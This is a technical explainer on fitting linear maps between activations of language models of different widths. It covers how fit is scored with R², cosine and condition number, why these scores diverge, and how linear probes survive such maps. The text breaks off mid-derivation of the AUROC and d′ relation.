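# What linear maps between neural network representations of different dimensions preserve and lose

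## Activation spaces, linear maps and how their fit is scored

A neural network transforms its input in stages called layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called its activation for that input. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and every layer produces one activation per token. When two networks process the same sentence, their activations usually have different lengths, but a researcher can fit a matrix that predicts one network's activations from the other's. This matrix, usually with a constant vector added to its output, is a linear map between the two activation spaces. It predicts the target model's activations from the source model's.

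Much of the demand for these maps comes from people who build tools on activations. A probe is a linear classifier that detects a concept in an activation, such as whether a statement is true. A steering vector is a vector added to a model's activation to change the model's behaviour. Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, point out that neither applies directly to a successor model, and that rebuilding them takes more work as developers release models faster. A map that takes little compute to fit might let the old tools work on the new model. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, make the same case for sparse autoencoders, which decompose activations into many separate features and take far more compute to train than a map does.

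Other researchers want to know whether separately trained networks come to organise information alike. They count it as evidence of this if a very simple map turns one network's activations into the other's. They also study the question with similarity scores such as CKA and CCA. CKA compares two models' pairwise similarities over the same inputs, and CCA finds the most correlated pairs of directions.

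Model stitching began with image classifiers. In *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (2014), Lenc and Vedaldi joined the early layers of one network to the late layers of another through a "stitching layer", which they trained to reduce the combined network's classification error. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak turned this into a general method for comparing networks in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021), and Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues extended it to layers of different shapes in *Model Stitching* (2023). Chen and colleagues also call their method stitching, but they fit their maps to the activations themselves, which takes less compute because it doesn't require backpropagation through the second network.

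### Why two activations cannot be compared entry by entry

The number of entries in an activation is the model's width at that layer, also called its hidden size. Developers fix it before training, along with the number of layers. *Gemma 2* (Gemma Team, Google DeepMind, 2024) lists widths of 2,304, 3,584 and 4,608 for the family's three model sizes. *Qwen2 Technical Report* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives widths from 896 to 8,192, with 1,536 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The forum study *Tested activation similarities across different LLM families* reports the same width for that model's successor, Qwen2.5-1.5B, which it compares with Gemma-2-2B, whose width is 2,304. Subtraction and angles are defined only for vectors with the same number of entries, so neither can be used to compare activations from these two models directly.

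Equal width does not make two models' activations comparable entry by entry. Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2-7B both have 3,584 entries, but the seventeenth entry in one has no particular relation to the seventeenth in the other. If you shuffle the entries in a trained model's activations and reorder all the weights that write or use them to match, every output stays the same. Training therefore doesn't favor one order over another, and the order that results depends on the random starting weights. *On the Direct Alignment of Latent Spaces* (Lähner and Moeller, 2023) makes the more general point that training can end in a great many local minima, so the raw values of two networks' vectors are not comparable even when the networks have learned much the same thing. Any correspondence has to come from how the two sets of activations vary together over many inputs.

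### Fitting the map

The first step is to choose a layer in each model. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) use the layer at about 0.44 of each model's depth. Chen and colleagues fix a layer in one model and search the other for the layer that correlates best with it.

Then both models process the same texts, and the researcher pairs up their activations. Pairing is harder when the models split text into different tokens. Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens and Qwen2 one of about 152,000, and a word that is a single token in one may be two or three in the other. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) uses the last piece of each word for tasks about words and the last token for tasks about whole sentences. The last token is a common choice because, as Sudakov and colleagues explain, only its activation can draw on the entire prompt.

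Sadeghi and Becker's procedure is a good specimen of the rest. They took 6,400 sentences from Wikipedia articles and used each twice, once whole and once cut to its first half, which gave 12,800 pairs of activations for any two models. Write $h_A(x)$ and $h_B(x)$ for the activations of models A and B on text $x$. The map from A to B consists of a matrix $M$ and a constant vector $b$, and the fit chooses them to minimise

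$$\sum_x \lVert h_B(x) - M h_A(x) - b \rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert M \rVert_F^2 .$$

The first term is the squared prediction error, and with $\alpha = 0$ the method is ordinary least squares. The second term, $\alpha$ times the sum of the squared entries of $M$, penalises large weights and makes the method ridge regression. Sadeghi and Becker set $\alpha$ by trying values on 3,200 further texts.

The penalty matters because the matrix has many weights relative to the amount of data. A full matrix from Gemma-2-2B to Qwen2.5-1.5B has about 3.5 million weights, 2,304 for each of the 1,536 target entries. With fewer than 2,304 texts, infinitely many matrices typically reproduce the training pairs perfectly. Lähner and Moeller then take the matrix with the smallest weights, but say it is unclear whether this solution is meaningful. The map has to be judged by its error on held-out texts, because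 a perfect fit on the training texts is not evidence that it is good.

One can see what the penalty does from the solution. Subtract the means and stack the source activations as the rows of a matrix $X$ and the target activations as the rows of $Y$. The minimising matrix is

$$M = Y^\top X \,(X^\top X + \alpha I)^{-1}.$$

$Y^\top X$ measures how source and target entries vary together (their cross-covariance, up to a constant). The inverse corrects for the source varying more in some directions than in others. It gives a direction with total squared variation $e$ the factor $1/(e+\alpha)$. With no penalty, a direction with $e = 0.01$ gets a factor of 100, which greatly magnifies any noise in it. With $\alpha = 1$, that factor drops to 0.99, while the factor for a direction with $e = 100$ barely changes, from 0.01 to 0.0099.

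### Orthogonal and low-rank maps, and the map back

A stricter constraint allows only rotation and reflection, which gives the orthogonal map, also called the Procrustes solution. It preserves every length and angle, whereas an unconstrained matrix can stretch, shrink and shear. To compute it, one decomposes the cross-covariance into a rotation, a set of stretches and a second rotation, and sets all the stretches to one. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) describes how ridge regression approaches this map when a heavy penalty suppresses the inverse in the formula above and leaves only the cross-covariance, up to scale. The resulting map has the same input and output directions as the orthogonal one but keeps the unequal stretches.

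*Tested activation similarities across different LLM families* treats orthogonal maps as possible only between models of equal width. Sadeghi and Becker extend them to unequal widths by setting as many singular values to one as the narrower model has dimensions. Such a map from 1,536 dimensions to 2,304 still preserves all lengths and angles, and its outputs fill a 1,536-dimensional subspace of the target space. In the other direction, it must send at least 768 independent directions to zero. An orthogonal map also cannot change scale. At the layers Sadeghi and Becker use, activations have a length of about 10 in Llama-3.1-8B and about 40,000 in Gemma-3-12B, so they use the orthogonal map only for comparisons that ignore length.

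A low-rank map carries only a limited number of directions from source to target. Its matrix is a product $AB$ that first reduces the source activation to $k$ numbers and then expands them to the target width. *Tested activation similarities across different LLM families* tries values of $k$ from 4 to 256. Between Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, $k = 4$ reduces the number of weights to fit from 3.5 million to 15,360, but the map loses everything outside four source directions. Unequal widths impose a milder version of the same limit on every linear map. Chen and colleagues note, for their transferred autoencoders, that nothing that passes through the smaller model can occupy more dimensions than that model has.

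For the map from B back to A, Sadeghi and Becker run a second regression with the roles exchanged. They do not invert the first matrix, which has no inverse when the widths differ. Even at equal widths, the fitted reverse map would differ from the inverse. For example, suppose each activation has a single entry with variance 1, and the two have a correlation of 0.7. Least squares gives a slope of 0.7 in each direction, so a round trip has slope 0.49. The inverse of the forward map has slope 1/0.7, about 1.43. Used to predict A from B, it has a mean squared error of 1.04, against 0.51 for the fitted reverse map and 1 for always guessing the mean. Chen and colleagues want round trips to return the original activation, so they fit both maps together and add a penalty when this fails.

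### Cosine, R² and condition number on a small matrix

Suppose the source model has three entries, the target two, and the fitted matrix is

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix sends $(1, 1, 0)$ to $(3, 3)$, which is three times as long, $(1, -1, 0)$ to $(1, -1)$, which has the same length, and $(0, 0, 1)$ to zero. These three input directions are perpendicular to one another, and so are the two nonzero outputs. Every matrix has such a set of directions, and the stretch factors along them are its singular values. Here they are 3 and 1, with the third direction lost. The condition number is the ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest nonzero one, which is 3 here and 1 for any orthogonal map. A map with a condition number near 1 is called well conditioned, meaning that it stretches all the directions it keeps by about the same amount. The condition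 number depends only on the matrix, not on the target model's true activations, and it leaves out the directions the matrix discards.

We can score the map on two held-out texts with source activations $(1, 0, 7)$ and $(-1, 0, -7)$ and true target activations $(1, 2)$ and $(-1, -2)$. The map predicts $(2, 1)$ and $(-2, -1)$. The third source entry doesn't affect these predictions, even though it is large.

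Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between the predicted and true vectors, which equals their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. A value of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles. For the first text it is $(2 \cdot 1 + 1 \cdot 2)/(\sqrt5 \cdot \sqrt5) = 0.8$, and the second text has the same value.

R² is the share of the target's variance that the map predicts. It equals one minus the ratio of the summed squared errors to the summed squared distances of the true activations from their mean. The errors here are $(1, -1)$ and $(-1, 1)$, and their squares sum to 4. The true activations have a mean of zero, and their squared lengths sum to 10, so R² is $1 - 4/10 = 0.6$. Always predicting the mean would score 0, and a map with a larger total squared error would score below 0. When *Thinking in Different Spaces* (2026)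 shuffled the target vectors, so that source and target no longer came from the same text, R² fell to about −0.22.

Doubling every entry of $M$ changes the predictions to $(4, 2)$ and $(-4, -2)$. The condition number is still 3 and the cosine is still 0.8, but R² falls to $1 - 18/10 = -0.8$.

An uncentred cosine can be close to one mostly because the true and predicted activations share a large mean. If we add $(10, 10)$ to all of them, as if the target model had a large constant component on every input, the first pair becomes $(12, 11)$ and $(11, 12)$. Its cosine rises to 0.996, although the map predicts the differences between texts no better than before. The centred cosine subtracts the mean activation first, so it is still 0.8.

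### Probes carried through a map

A probe consists of a weight vector $w$ and a threshold. It multiplies each entry of an activation by its weight, adds up the products, and compares the resulting score with the threshold. To train one, a researcher collects activations for texts with known labels, such as positive and negative reviews, and fits the weights, often by logistic regression.

The usual measure of a probe's quality is AUROC, the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. If three positive examples score 3, 2 and 0 and two negative ones score 1 and −1, the positive example scores higher in five of the six pairs, so AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so adding a constant to all of them or multiplying them all by a positive number does not change it.

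To use a probe from model A on model B, one maps B's activations into A's space and applies the probe there. This is called a carried probe, and it needs no labels from B. Because the map runs from B to A, the difference between a reverse map and an inverse matters in practice. Sadeghi and Becker do the equivalent in one step, multiplying the probe's weights by the transpose of the map's matrix to get a probe for B. The map's constant vector then only shifts every score by the same amount, which doesn't change AUROC but may require a new threshold for yes-or-no answers.

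A refitted probe is trained afresh, with labels, on the mapped activations, so it tests whether the information is still present anywhere in them. A carried probe keeps its old weights, so it works only if the map also puts the information where those weights can pick it up. The text used to fit the map matters too. Sadeghi and Becker fit theirs on neutral text with no concept labels, so a carried probe cannot succeed because the map was trained on the concept.

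These scores do not all rise and fall together, and R² alone can make a useful map look poor. A map can have a condition number near one and still reach only a modest centred cosine on held-out text, while a probe carried through it classifies nearly as well as one trained in the target model. In Sadeghi and Becker's experiments, the ridge maps had an R² of only 0.13 to 0.47 on the texts about the concepts, yet the carried probes kept 81 to 91% of the AUROC above 0.5 that the target's own probes achieved.

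## Why a well-conditioned map can reach only a modest cosine

For a least-squares map, the centred cosine is the square root of R², so a cosine of 0.6 corresponds to an R² of 0.36. Both depend on how much of the target's variation the source predicts. The condition number depends only on the map's matrix, and it can equal 1 at any cosine.

### The cosine as the square root of R²

Subtract the mean activation from each side, and let $y$ be a true target activation and $\hat y$ its prediction. Over the texts used in the fit, the errors of a least-squares map are orthogonal to its predictions in total:

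$$\sum_x (y-\hat y)\cdot \hat y = 0 .$$

The sum must be zero because the matrix already has the smallest total squared error. If the sum were positive, multiplying the whole matrix by a number slightly above one would lower that error, and if it were negative, a number slightly below one would.

It follows that $\sum y\cdot\hat y$ equals $\sum\lVert\hat y\rVert^2$. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared lengths of the predictions and of the errors add up to those of the true activations, so R² is the ratio of $\sum\lVert\hat y\rVert^2$ to $\sum\lVert y\rVert^2$. Now pool the cosine over all texts, which means summing the products and the squared lengths before dividing:

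$$\cos_{\text{pooled}}=\frac{\sum y\cdot\hat y}{\sqrt{\sum\lVert y\rVert^2}\,\sqrt{\sum\lVert\hat y\rVert^2}}=\sqrt{\frac{\sum\lVert\hat y\rVert^2}{\sum\lVert y\rVert^2}}=\sqrt{R^2}.$$

| R² | Pooled cosine | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.32 | 72° |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 60° |
| 0.50 | 0.71 | 45° |
| 0.67 | 0.82 | 35° |
| 0.81 | 0.90 | 26° |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 18° |

At a cosine of 0.5, the map leaves three quarters of the variance unexplained.

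The equality is exact only on the texts used in the fit. On new texts the errors are no longer exactly orthogonal to the predictions. A ridge penalty breaks the equality even on the old texts, because it makes the weights smaller than least squares would. A more general identity covers these cases. Let $c$ be the pooled cosine, and let $r=\sqrt{\sum\lVert\hat y\rVert^2/\sum\lVert y\rVert^2}$ be the overall length of the predictions relative to the true activations. Then

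$$R^2=c^2-(r-c)^2$$

for any predictions on any texts, provided both scores subtract the same mean. The small matrix in the earlier example had $c=0.8$ and $r=1$, which gives $0.64-0.04=0.6$. Doubling its entries made $r=2$ and R² $0.64-1.44=-0.8$. The last term is the cost of predictions with the wrong length. Since it can only lower R², a positive pooled cosine is always at least the square root of R². Sadeghi and Becker report an R² of 0.48 to 0.70 for their ridge maps on held-out neutral text. If they pool the variance of all entries, the pooled cosines there were at least 0.69 to 0.84.

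The average of the individual texts' cosines can differ greatly from the pooled cosine. Suppose the true activations are $(10,0)$, $(-10,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$, and the predictions are $(10,0)$, $(-10,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$. The first two predictions are perfect and the last two are perpendicular to the true activations, so the average cosine is 0.5. The pooled cosine is 0.99 because it gives more weight to texts with long activations.

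### What the condition number leaves out

Suppose the target activations are $y=Mx+e$, where $x$ is the source activation and $e$ is noise unrelated to it. With enough texts, least squares recovers $M$ whatever the amount of noise. Without noise, the cosine is 1. If the noise has as much variance as $Mx$, R² is 0.5 and the cosine is 0.71. If it has three times as much, R² is 0.25 and the cosine is 0.5. The condition number of $M$ is the same in all three cases, and it is 1 if $M$ is orthogonal.

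A linear map that predicts its target exactly can also be badly conditioned. If the first target entry is 1,000 times the first source entry, and the second target entry equals the second source entry, the map is exact but has a condition number of 1,000.

Tsitsulin, Munkhoeva and Perozzi (2023) derive the smallest squared error that linear regression can reach from a given set of activations. This error is the part of the target's variation across examples that no weighted sum of the source entries can reproduce, so computing it requires the target. They also use the condition number, which can be computed from a single matrix, to bound how far noise can move a regression solution. A map's condition number is similarly relevant to the stability of refitted probes.

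No published study appears to report a map's condition number together with its cosine, so the claim rests on the algebra. The nearest case is *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training*, a 2026 paper that fits orthogonal maps, which have a condition number of 1 by construction, between models of unequal width. On a set of vision tasks, the maps raised the cosine on held-out data by 328% on average. A rise of that size could take the cosine from 0.1 to 0.43 or from 0.2 to 0.86, so it is hard to tell from the percentage how good the final alignment was. In the code repository *Linear operators between language model families*, an orthogonal map explained only 0.22 of the variance, which is an absolute figure but not a cosine.

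Some researchers use condition numbers to predict alignment, but they compute them from the data, not from the map. In *The Secret is in the Spectra*, Dubossarsky, Vulić and colleagues (2020) studied word vectors in many languages, including hundreds of language pairs for word translation. They found that measures based on the singular values of each language's table of word vectors correlate strongly with how well tasks carry over between languages. One of these measures combines the two tables' condition numbers. A large condition number means that the word vectors vary far more in some directions than in others, which can make a map harder to learn from noisy data.

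They also warn that the smallest singular value may be mostly noise, and they replace it with a larger one to get an "effective" condition number. A fitted map has the same problem, since one poorly estimated direction can determine its condition number. The estimate converges slowly even for a table of activations. Tsitsulin and colleagues needed 65,536 ImageNet images to get within about 5% of the condition number for the full training set.

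### Narrow source, wide target

A linear map from a narrow model to a wide one can reach only part of the target space, however much data is used to fit it. An orthogonal map from Qwen2.5-1.5B to Gemma-2-2B, for instance, reaches only a 1,536-dimensional subspace. If the target's variance were spread evenly over all 2,304 directions, that subspace would hold $1536/2304=0.667$ of it. R² could then not exceed 0.667, and the pooled cosine could not exceed 0.816, whether the matrix was orthogonal, with a condition number of 1, or unconstrained.

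Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so the ceiling on R² is the share of variance in the target's top 1,536 principal components, the perpendicular directions ranked by how much the activations vary along them. This share is usually close to one. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found that one or two components account for 50 to 90% of the variance in the middle layers of some models, while other models need hundreds, which is still well below 1,536.

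*Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (2026) measures the same concentration with the participation ratio, $(\sum\lambda_i)^2/\sum\lambda_i^2$, where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along component $i$. The ratio is 1 if one direction has all the variance and equals the width if all directions share it equally. In the middle layer of a Qwen2.5 model of width 896, the ratio was 1.09, and a single direction held at least 90% of the variance. Variance is much more spread out in the final layer of Pythia-70m, which has a width of 512 and a ratio of 113. There, the top 309 components held 90% of the variance. A source two thirds as wide would have 341 dimensions, enough for an R² above 0.9 and a cosine above 0.95.

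Even when the cosine ceiling is high, the remaining directions still affect the output, though they carry very little variance. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* also tested how many dimensions each model needs to keep its behavior within 5% of the original. All six models needed 70 to 90% of their width.

The method can limit the fit more than the models' widths do. *Linear operators between language model families* first reduced its source models to 768 components. That kept 98.6% of the variance in Qwen2.5-0.5B but only 75.7% in the 7B model, and R² fell from 0.580 to 0.547 as the source grew. The fixed number of components caused this apparent decline. When the repository's author instead kept 85% of the variance in every model, R² rose with size, from 0.512 to 0.572.

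Mapping to a smaller width has no such ceiling, because the source has enough dimensions to fill the target space. But it discards source directions, at least 768 of them from Gemma-2-2B to Qwen2.5-1.5B. *Information-Theoretic Quality Metric of Low-Dimensional Embeddings* (Gutiérrez-Bernal, Medel Cobaxin and Galindo González, 2025) points out that when three dimensions are reduced to two, one direction must disappear or merge with the others. R² does not measure this loss. If the source activation is $(u,v)$ and the target is just $u$, the map predicts the target perfectly but loses $v$ entirely.

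### Other reasons for a poor fit

Most of the shortfall can come from target variance that no linear function of the source predicts. The source may lack the information or may encode it nonlinearly. Suppose a target entry is the square of a source entry that is distributed symmetrically around zero. The source entry determines the target entry completely, but their correlation is zero, so a linear map predicts none of the variation. In *Linear operators between language model families*, linear maps into GPT-2 had an R² of 0.37 to 0.47, while maps into OLMo-1B from five other models had an R² of only 0.14 to 0.21. One of those five was the much larger Mistral-7B, so a larger source evidently does not help if its activations do not vary linearly with the target's.

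Ridge regression lowers R² by shrinking the predictions. Along a source direction with total squared variation $e$, it keeps a fraction $e/(e+\alpha)$ of what least squares would predict. If this fraction were the same for all directions, the predicted vectors would get shorter without turning, which would lower R² but not the cosine. For example, with $c=0.7$, least squares has $r=0.7$ and an R² of 0.49. Halving all predictions lowers R² to 0.37 and leaves the cosine at 0.7. In practice the penalty shrinks the low-variance directions most, which turns the predictions and lowers the cosine if those directions helped.

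Researchers accept some shrinkage because fitting without a penalty on too few texts is often worse. Suppose a source with 2,304 entries would predict half of the target's variance if the sample were unlimited, for an R² of 0.50 and a cosine of 0.71. If the activations are normally distributed, regression theory gives a map fitted without a penalty on 12,800 texts, as many as Sadeghi and Becker used, an R² of about 0.59 on those texts but only 0.39 on new ones, where the pooled cosine is about 0.64.

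A linear map can fit perfectly when there are too few texts, and similarity scores have a related problem. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) points out that a score unaffected by any invertible linear transformation gives the same result for all representations at least as wide as the number of examples.

*PRISM* (2026), which maps steering directions from smaller models to larger ones, also reduces the number of weights. It centres the activations, keeps only the top principal components of each model and fits a ridge regression between them. It chooses the number of components and the penalty by the error on separate texts, and 256 components worked best for all three pairs of models. Keeping only these components reduces noise, but it also caps R² at the share of the larger model's variance in its top 256 components.

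A map that fits well on its own kind of text may fit badly on another. *Linear operators between language model families* reports an R² of 0.440 on the web text used for fitting and, without refitting, 0.389 on Wikipedia, 0.366 on The Pile (a mixed collection of texts), and 0.172 on code. Sadeghi and Becker saw a similar decline from Wikipedia sentences to the texts about their concepts, with an R² of 0.23 to 0.47 on restaurant and business reviews and 0.13 to 0.26 on true-or-false questions. The R² of their map from Gemma-3-12B to Qwen3.5-9B dropped from 0.53 on neutral text to 0.13 on the questions, which lowered the smallest pooled cosine compatible with it from 0.73 to 0.36, even though the matrix and its condition number were the same. This is likely in part because the questions all follow one template, so they vary in fewer ways than Wikipedia sentences do, and perhaps in directions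 that had little influence on the fit.

The choice of layers matters because what a linear map can recover changes with depth. *Model Internal Sleuthing* found that a linear probe on Qwen2.5-1.5B identifies a word's dictionary form with 84.5% accuracy at the first layer and 59.9% at the last. Accuracy for the word's inflection, such as plural or past tense, stays above 91% at every depth the paper lists. A late layer may therefore predict an early one poorly even within the same model.

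*Linear operators between language model families* pairs layers by relative depth when comparing families, and its author expects that matching them by CKA would give higher scores. Sharing one matrix across all layer pairs also lowers the fit. From Qwen2.5-1.5B to GPT-2, R² was 0.437 with a shared matrix and 0.556 with a separate matrix for each pair. Sudakov and colleagues learn maps between many layers of each model, so they don't have to match layers one to one.

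### A few very large coordinates

R² and the pooled cosine count every unit of variance equally, and in some models a few coordinates have nearly all of it. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes coordinates with values hundreds or thousands of times the typical size, which occur at a single token position and hardly change from input to input. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) found that they often fall on the first token, a full stop or a line break. That token's activation vector is then much longer than all the others, which creates a dominant singular value in the activation matrix. *Model Internal Sleuthing* found maximum values of about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B.

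Massive activations can be very easy to predict. In Qwen3-4B, *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that the affected token's activation keeps nearly the same length and direction across inputs and through the middle layers. Suppose one token in 1,000 has an activation of length 1,000 and all others have length 10. That token accounts for 91% of the summed squared length. A map that predicts its usual activation, and the mean for every other token, has an R² of about 0.91 and a pooled cosine of 0.95, but predicts nothing about the differences among the other 999 tokens. Centring barely changes this, because only a thousandth of the massive activation enters the mean over all tokens.

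R² can also understate how well a map works. A map that predicts the 999 ordinary tokens perfectly but misses the exceptional one has an R² of only 0.09. Leaving exceptional tokens out of the evaluation solves the problem, and averaging the cosines of individual tokens reduces it, since each token then counts equally. Neither helps if the same few coordinates are large on every token, but one can then divide each coordinate by its standard deviation before scoring.

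Cosines within a single model have the same weakness. *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models* (2026) compared two ways of identifying a persona from a model's activations. Linear probes reached an average AUROC of 0.972 in a Llama model, 0.733 in a Qwen model and 0.804 in a Mistral model. Classifying each activation by its nearest neighbours in cosine similarity scored about 0.2 lower in all three. Keeping only ten directions from the probes' weights, out of 4,096 dimensions, closed more than half of that gap, because the other directions had obscured the persona information in the cosine.

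### How a shared mean inflates the cosine

The larger the mean's share of the summed squared length, the more it inflates an uncentred cosine. Suppose the mean vector accounts for 90% of the summed squared length. Predicting the mean every time, without using the source model, then gives a pooled cosine of $\sqrt{0.9}\approx0.95$ and an R² of zero.

The mean is large enough in real models for this to matter. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) averages the activations of each token type and measures how far these averages lie from the overall mean. If the typical distance is $d$ times the length of the mean, the mean accounts for about $1/(1+d^2)$ of the averages' squared length, and predicting the mean for every token type would give a cosine of about the square root of that. In GPT-2, the cosine would be about 0.78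 in the early and middle layers, where $d$ is about 0.8, and 0.96 at the last layer, where $d$ is about 0.3. In the deeper layers of Gemma-2, where $d$ is 0.6 to 0.7, it would be 0.82 to 0.86. It would be somewhat lower for individual activations, which scatter more than their averages.

Comparing unrelated inputs is a quick way to detect the problem. If the activations have similar lengths, the average cosine between random pairs is roughly the fraction of their squared length that comes from the mean. Always predicting the mean scores about the square root of that fraction. *The False Resonance* (2026) found cosines of 0.92 to 0.98 between random recordings in a model of emotional speech, so a constant prediction would score about 0.96 to 0.99. *Lost in State Space* (2026) reports a more extreme case in Mamba, a language model that carries a running state from token to token. The final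 states for ten sentences on subjects such as cats, quantum mechanics and pizza had an average cosine of 0.9999. Averaging the same model's outputs over the tokens instead gave a cosine of 0.453.

Subtracting the mean usually removes most of this shared component. In *Ablating Archetypes* (2026), the average cosine between the centres of activation clusters fell from 0.362 to 0.002 for the language model Pythia-160M, and from 0.298 to −0.001 for the image model DINOv2. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026) cites earlier work that found the same pattern in token embeddings, which lie far from the origin but spread almost evenly around their own mean.

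The effect of centring depends on the score and the model. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) measured how much activations from different languages share neighbourhoods. Centring changed the word-level score by at most 0.010 and the sentence-level score by up to 0.127.

The mean should come from the texts used to score the map. If the test texts are all product reviews and the subtracted mean comes from Wikipedia sentences, whatever the reviews have in common stays in the vectors and inflates the cosine again. *The False Resonance* computes a separate mean for each evaluation dataset.

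A constant prediction is also a useful baseline. *Steering Awareness* (2025) fits a linear map, with an added constant, from a concept's steering vector to the change it causes at a later layer of the same model. On held-out concepts, the cosine between the predicted and actual changes was 0.85. A constant vector scored 0.31 and a rescaled steering vector scored 0.44, so most of the agreement required the full matrix.

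A constant is too weak a baseline for activations taken at every token, because much of the variation around the mean comes from the current token. Two models that both process the word "river" will have activations typical of "river", even if they have nothing else in common. *Linear operators between language model families* therefore predicts the target from the identity of the current token, using an indicator for each frequent token, and reports the gain in R² over that prediction. By this measure, the map from Qwen2.5-1.5B to GPT-2 had an R² of 0.437, and a control with random weights had 0.039. According to the repository, R² without the token baseline is high even for unrelated models.

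## Which linear readouts survive a map

Researchers who report that a probe still works after a linear map may have refitted a probe on the mapped activations, applied the target model's own probe to them, or carried a probe over from the source model. A refitted probe can work even if the map's entries are random numbers. The other two almost never work with a random map, because their weights are fixed in advance and the map has to match them.

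### Refitted probes

Let $x$ be a source activation and $Mx+b$ its mapped version. A probe on the mapped activations has a weight vector $v$, with one weight per target entry, and its score is

$$v^\top(Mx+b)=(M^\top v)^\top x+v^\top b .$$

The right-hand side is a weighted sum of the source entries plus a constant. Every probe on the mapped activations therefore gives the same scores as a source probe with weights $M^\top v$, so a linear map never adds linearly decodable information. When labels are scarce, a probe refitted on the mapped activations may still beat one trained on the source activations, because a map that drops noisy directions makes training easier. With unlimited labels, the refitted probe can do no better than the best source probe.

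The map keeps all of the information if its rank equals the source width, which means it sends no source direction to zero. A source probe with weights $w$ survives if some $v$ satisfies $M^\top v=w$, and under this rank condition such a $v$ exists for every $w$. The target must be at least as wide as the source, but the two models need not have anything in common. For example, a random matrix that maps the 1,536 entries of a Qwen2.5-1.5B activation to 2,304 outputs almost certainly loses no direction. A probe refitted on those outputs could do as well as one on the original activations, even though no second model is involved.

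The success of a refitted probe is evidence about the source model and the rank of the map, not about agreement with the target. Refitting is a harder test when the map has few outputs. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses a random matrix to reduce each activation to 64 numbers, as a control for its probes. It then trains a probe on those numbers to measure how much of the information survives.

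### Where conditioning matters

A source direction with a small nonzero singular value can still be recovered in principle, but it is harder to use. If a map multiplies a direction by 0.01, a probe needs a weight 100 times as large to give that direction its original influence on the score. The larger weight also amplifies any noise that enters after the map, such as rounding error, by a factor of 100. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 in the mapped activation then has the same effect on the score as noise with a standard deviation of 5 in the source.

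Most training methods also penalise large weights. Sadeghi and Becker compute their probes directly from the formula

$$w_\lambda\propto(\Sigma_W+\lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu ,$$

where $\Delta\mu$ is the difference between the mean activations of the two classes, $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance within the classes, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty. Suppose two source directions provide independent evidence about a concept, and the class means are 2 apart along each, with a spread of 1. A probe that uses both equally has an AUROC of 0.977 if the scores follow normal distributions. Now apply the map with singular values 1 and 0.01, and refit with $\lambda=0.01$. The formula gives the shrunken direction only a hundredth of the other's influence on the score, and AUROC falls to 0.923, about what the first direction achieves alone.

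The map has destroyed nothing here, and a smaller penalty would recover the lost accuracy. Dividing each entry by its standard deviation before training, as many researchers do, would also help. It would help less if the shrunken direction were a mixture of many entries that each vary a lot for other reasons. The condition number measures how uneven the shrinkage can be, so it is relevant to how many labels, how much numerical precision and how weak a penalty a refitted probe needs.

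### The target's own probe on predicted activations

Now suppose that a researcher trains a probe with weights $w$ on the target's true activations and applies it, unchanged, to the map's predictions. Write the prediction as $\hat y=y+e$, where $y$ is the true activation and $e$ the error. The score is

$$w\cdot\hat y=w\cdot y+w\cdot e .$$

Only the error's component along $w$ affects this probe's score. If the target has 1,536 dimensions, the predictions can be wrong by any amount in the 1,535 dimensions perpendicular to $w$ without changing the score.

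A probe can therefore work on predictions that have only a modest cosine with the target. Suppose the target's variance is spread evenly over 100 directions, and the map predicts 25 of them perfectly and the other 75 not at all. R² is then 0.25 and the pooled cosine is 0.5. A probe along one of the 25 directions keeps its full accuracy, while a probe along one of the other 75 performs at chance. Even a map with an R² of 0.99 can reduce a probe to chance if the unexplained 1% of the variance lies along the direction the probe uses.

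An error along $w$ that is the same for every text shifts all the scores equally and leaves AUROC unchanged. A random error unrelated to the class widens the spread of scores within each class. An error that tends to be negative for positive examples and positive for negative ones brings the class means closer together.

A prediction error can even improve a probe. The target's score usually includes some variation unrelated to the concept. If the source doesn't share that variation, the map can't predict it, and the predicted scores lack it. Suppose the class means are 3 apart, the standard deviation within each class is 1, and half of the variance within each class is unrelated to the concept and missing from the source. The predicted scores then have a standard deviation of 0.71 within each class, and AUROC rises from 0.983 to 0.999. The missing variation still lowers R².

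### The separation d′ and the ceiling of AUROC

AUROC has a maximum of 1, so it barely changes when a very good probe gets moderately worse. The separation $d'$, which is the distance between the mean scores of the two classes divided by the spread within each class, has no maximum.

If both classes have normally distributed scores with the same spread, each measure determines the other. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, gives the derivation. Let the spread be $\sigma$ and the means $d'\sigma$ apart. Draw one positive and one negative example at random. The difference between their scores has a mean of $d'\sigma$ and, because the two variances add, a standard deviation of $\sqrt2\,\sigma$. AUROC is the chance that this difference is above zero, so

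$$\text{AUROC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt2}\right),\qquad d'=\sqrt2\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC}),$$

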